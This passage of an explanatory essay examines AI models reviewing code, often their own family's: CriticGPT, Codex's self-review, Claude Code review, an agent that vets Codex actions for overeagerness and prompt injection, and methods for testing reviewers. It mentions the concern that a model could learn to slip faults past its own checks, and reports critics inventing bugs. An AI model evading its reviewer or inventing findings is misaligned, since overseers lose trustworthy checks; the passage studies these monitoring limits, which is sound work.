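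The researchers tested critic models on two sets of bugs, ones that contractors had inserted and real ChatGPT bugs that a contractor had already noticed. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on real ones. The contractors had selected the inserted bugs for subtlety, so people found them harder to spot than the real ones, the reverse of what Mahmud found with altered operators. The real bugs were probably easier to find than average, since someone had already caught each of them.

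Training on planted bugs also helped critics find real ones. When McAleese and colleagues left the code with planted bugs out of the training data, the resulting critics did much worse on both kinds of bug. The attempt to teach self-correction with synthetic errors failed. The results may differ because people wrote the planted bugs and rated the critiques, and because CriticGPT only had to report problems in code it was given.

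CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT with a prompt. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

With a larger bonus, the selected critiques were longer, caught more bugs and contained more false claims. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones missed about as few serious problems as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

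In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated flawless. Contractors who checked the problems it reported lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the examples rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had questioned, and its comments may have influenced the contractors. None of these tests compared CriticGPT's success on ChatGPT's code with its success on code from an unrelated model.

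### One model as both writer and reviewer

OpenAI's later reviewer is part of Codex, the company's coding agent. Early versions of automated code review usually gave the model only the changed lines. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, it found more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

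Trębacz and colleagues describe the writer and the reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

This difference doesn't measure missed errors. The reviewer may have been wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may have cared less about fixing it. Human-written and Codex-written changes may also involve different kinds of work.

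A second test measured recall. Trębacz and colleagues collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They varied how much GPT-5.1-Codex could reason when looking for these problems. It consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and reducing its reasoning lowered recall more on the Codex-written code.

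The lower recall fits the selection problem, but Codex's remaining bugs could equally be hard for every reviewer. Testing a model from another company on both sets would have helped distinguish these explanations. If that model had the same difficulty with Codex's code, the shared knowledge of writer and reviewer would not explain the gap. The true gap could also be larger than the measured one, because the test includes only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and so omits those that both generations of reviewer miss.

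Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by Codex. That conclusion fits the 46% and 53% figures better than it fits the recall test. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to slip faults past its own checks, but acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this directly. The share of comments that code authors act on would be a poor warning sign, because a fault the reviewer misses produces no comment.

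Anthropic also uses its own model to review code that the same model family writes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes agents that search a proposed change for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings to filter out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

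The 1% figure is probably lower than the true share of wrong findings, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. It also doesn't measure what the agents missed. *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test that is closer to a measure of misses. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. These bugs were hard to catch, since engineers had missed all of them at the time. However, Anthropic attributes that code to its engineers, and Claude now writes most of the company's new code. The test therefore doesn't show how many of Claude's own bugs a Claude reviewer would catch.

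Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report catch rates for a related use, in which a separate agent approves or rejects risky actions by Codex. In synthetic cases, the reviewing agent rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. It approved 99.1% of real requests.

### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

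A developer should test a reviewer on work by the model it will review, in the format the real system will use, because fixed examples can hide self-attribution bias. Bugs found after release are a good source of natural errors because the original review missed them. The developer should record who wrote each piece of code and repeat the test when the writing model changes. A result like Anthropic's third could then be reported separately for human-written and model-written code.

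The test also needs correct work, to show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. All of Song's artefacts contained planted errors, so the study can't measure this rate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is not a substitute because it also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. Its precision is 89% if half of the changes are faulty, but 30% if only 5% are, which is closer to ordinary work.

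How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an error costs. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a possible bug as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct report saves an hour, checking any report takes 10 minutes, and a wrong one wastes another 20, reports are worthwhile when more than 37.5% are correct. If a correct report saves ten hours, about 5% is enough. OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in the reviewer people see, because people stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. For the automatic checks it uses while training models, it prefers to catch as many errors as possible. The developer should compare reviewers at a similar rate of false alarms, since prompting for bugs can raise the number caught just by making the reviewer more likely to flag anything.

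A second model may help because it is different or because it is better. One test is to compare a mixed pair of reviews, one from each model, with two reviews from each model alone. If only ability mattered, the mixed pair should perform between the other two pairs. To show that the difference between the models helps, it has to beat both at a similar rate of false alarms. In Song's data the mixed pair beat both, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance.

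Having each model review both its own work and the other's gives a more direct answer. This table's figures for the share of errors caught are invented.

| Writer | Model A reviews | Model B reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 55% |

Replacing A with B as the reviewer of A's work raises the catch rate by 25 points, but on B's work A catches 5 points more than B. If both models have the same handicap when reviewing their own work, that handicap is the average of 25 and 5, or 15 points, and the other 10 points of the gain come from B being the better reviewer. Song's studies cover only the first row, because Claude wrote all the artefacts. Song recommends that future work vary the writer, the reviewer and the session independently. Such a test would need many more errors than the 145 in Song's, which were too few to narrow the effect of a mixed pair beyond a range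 from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10.
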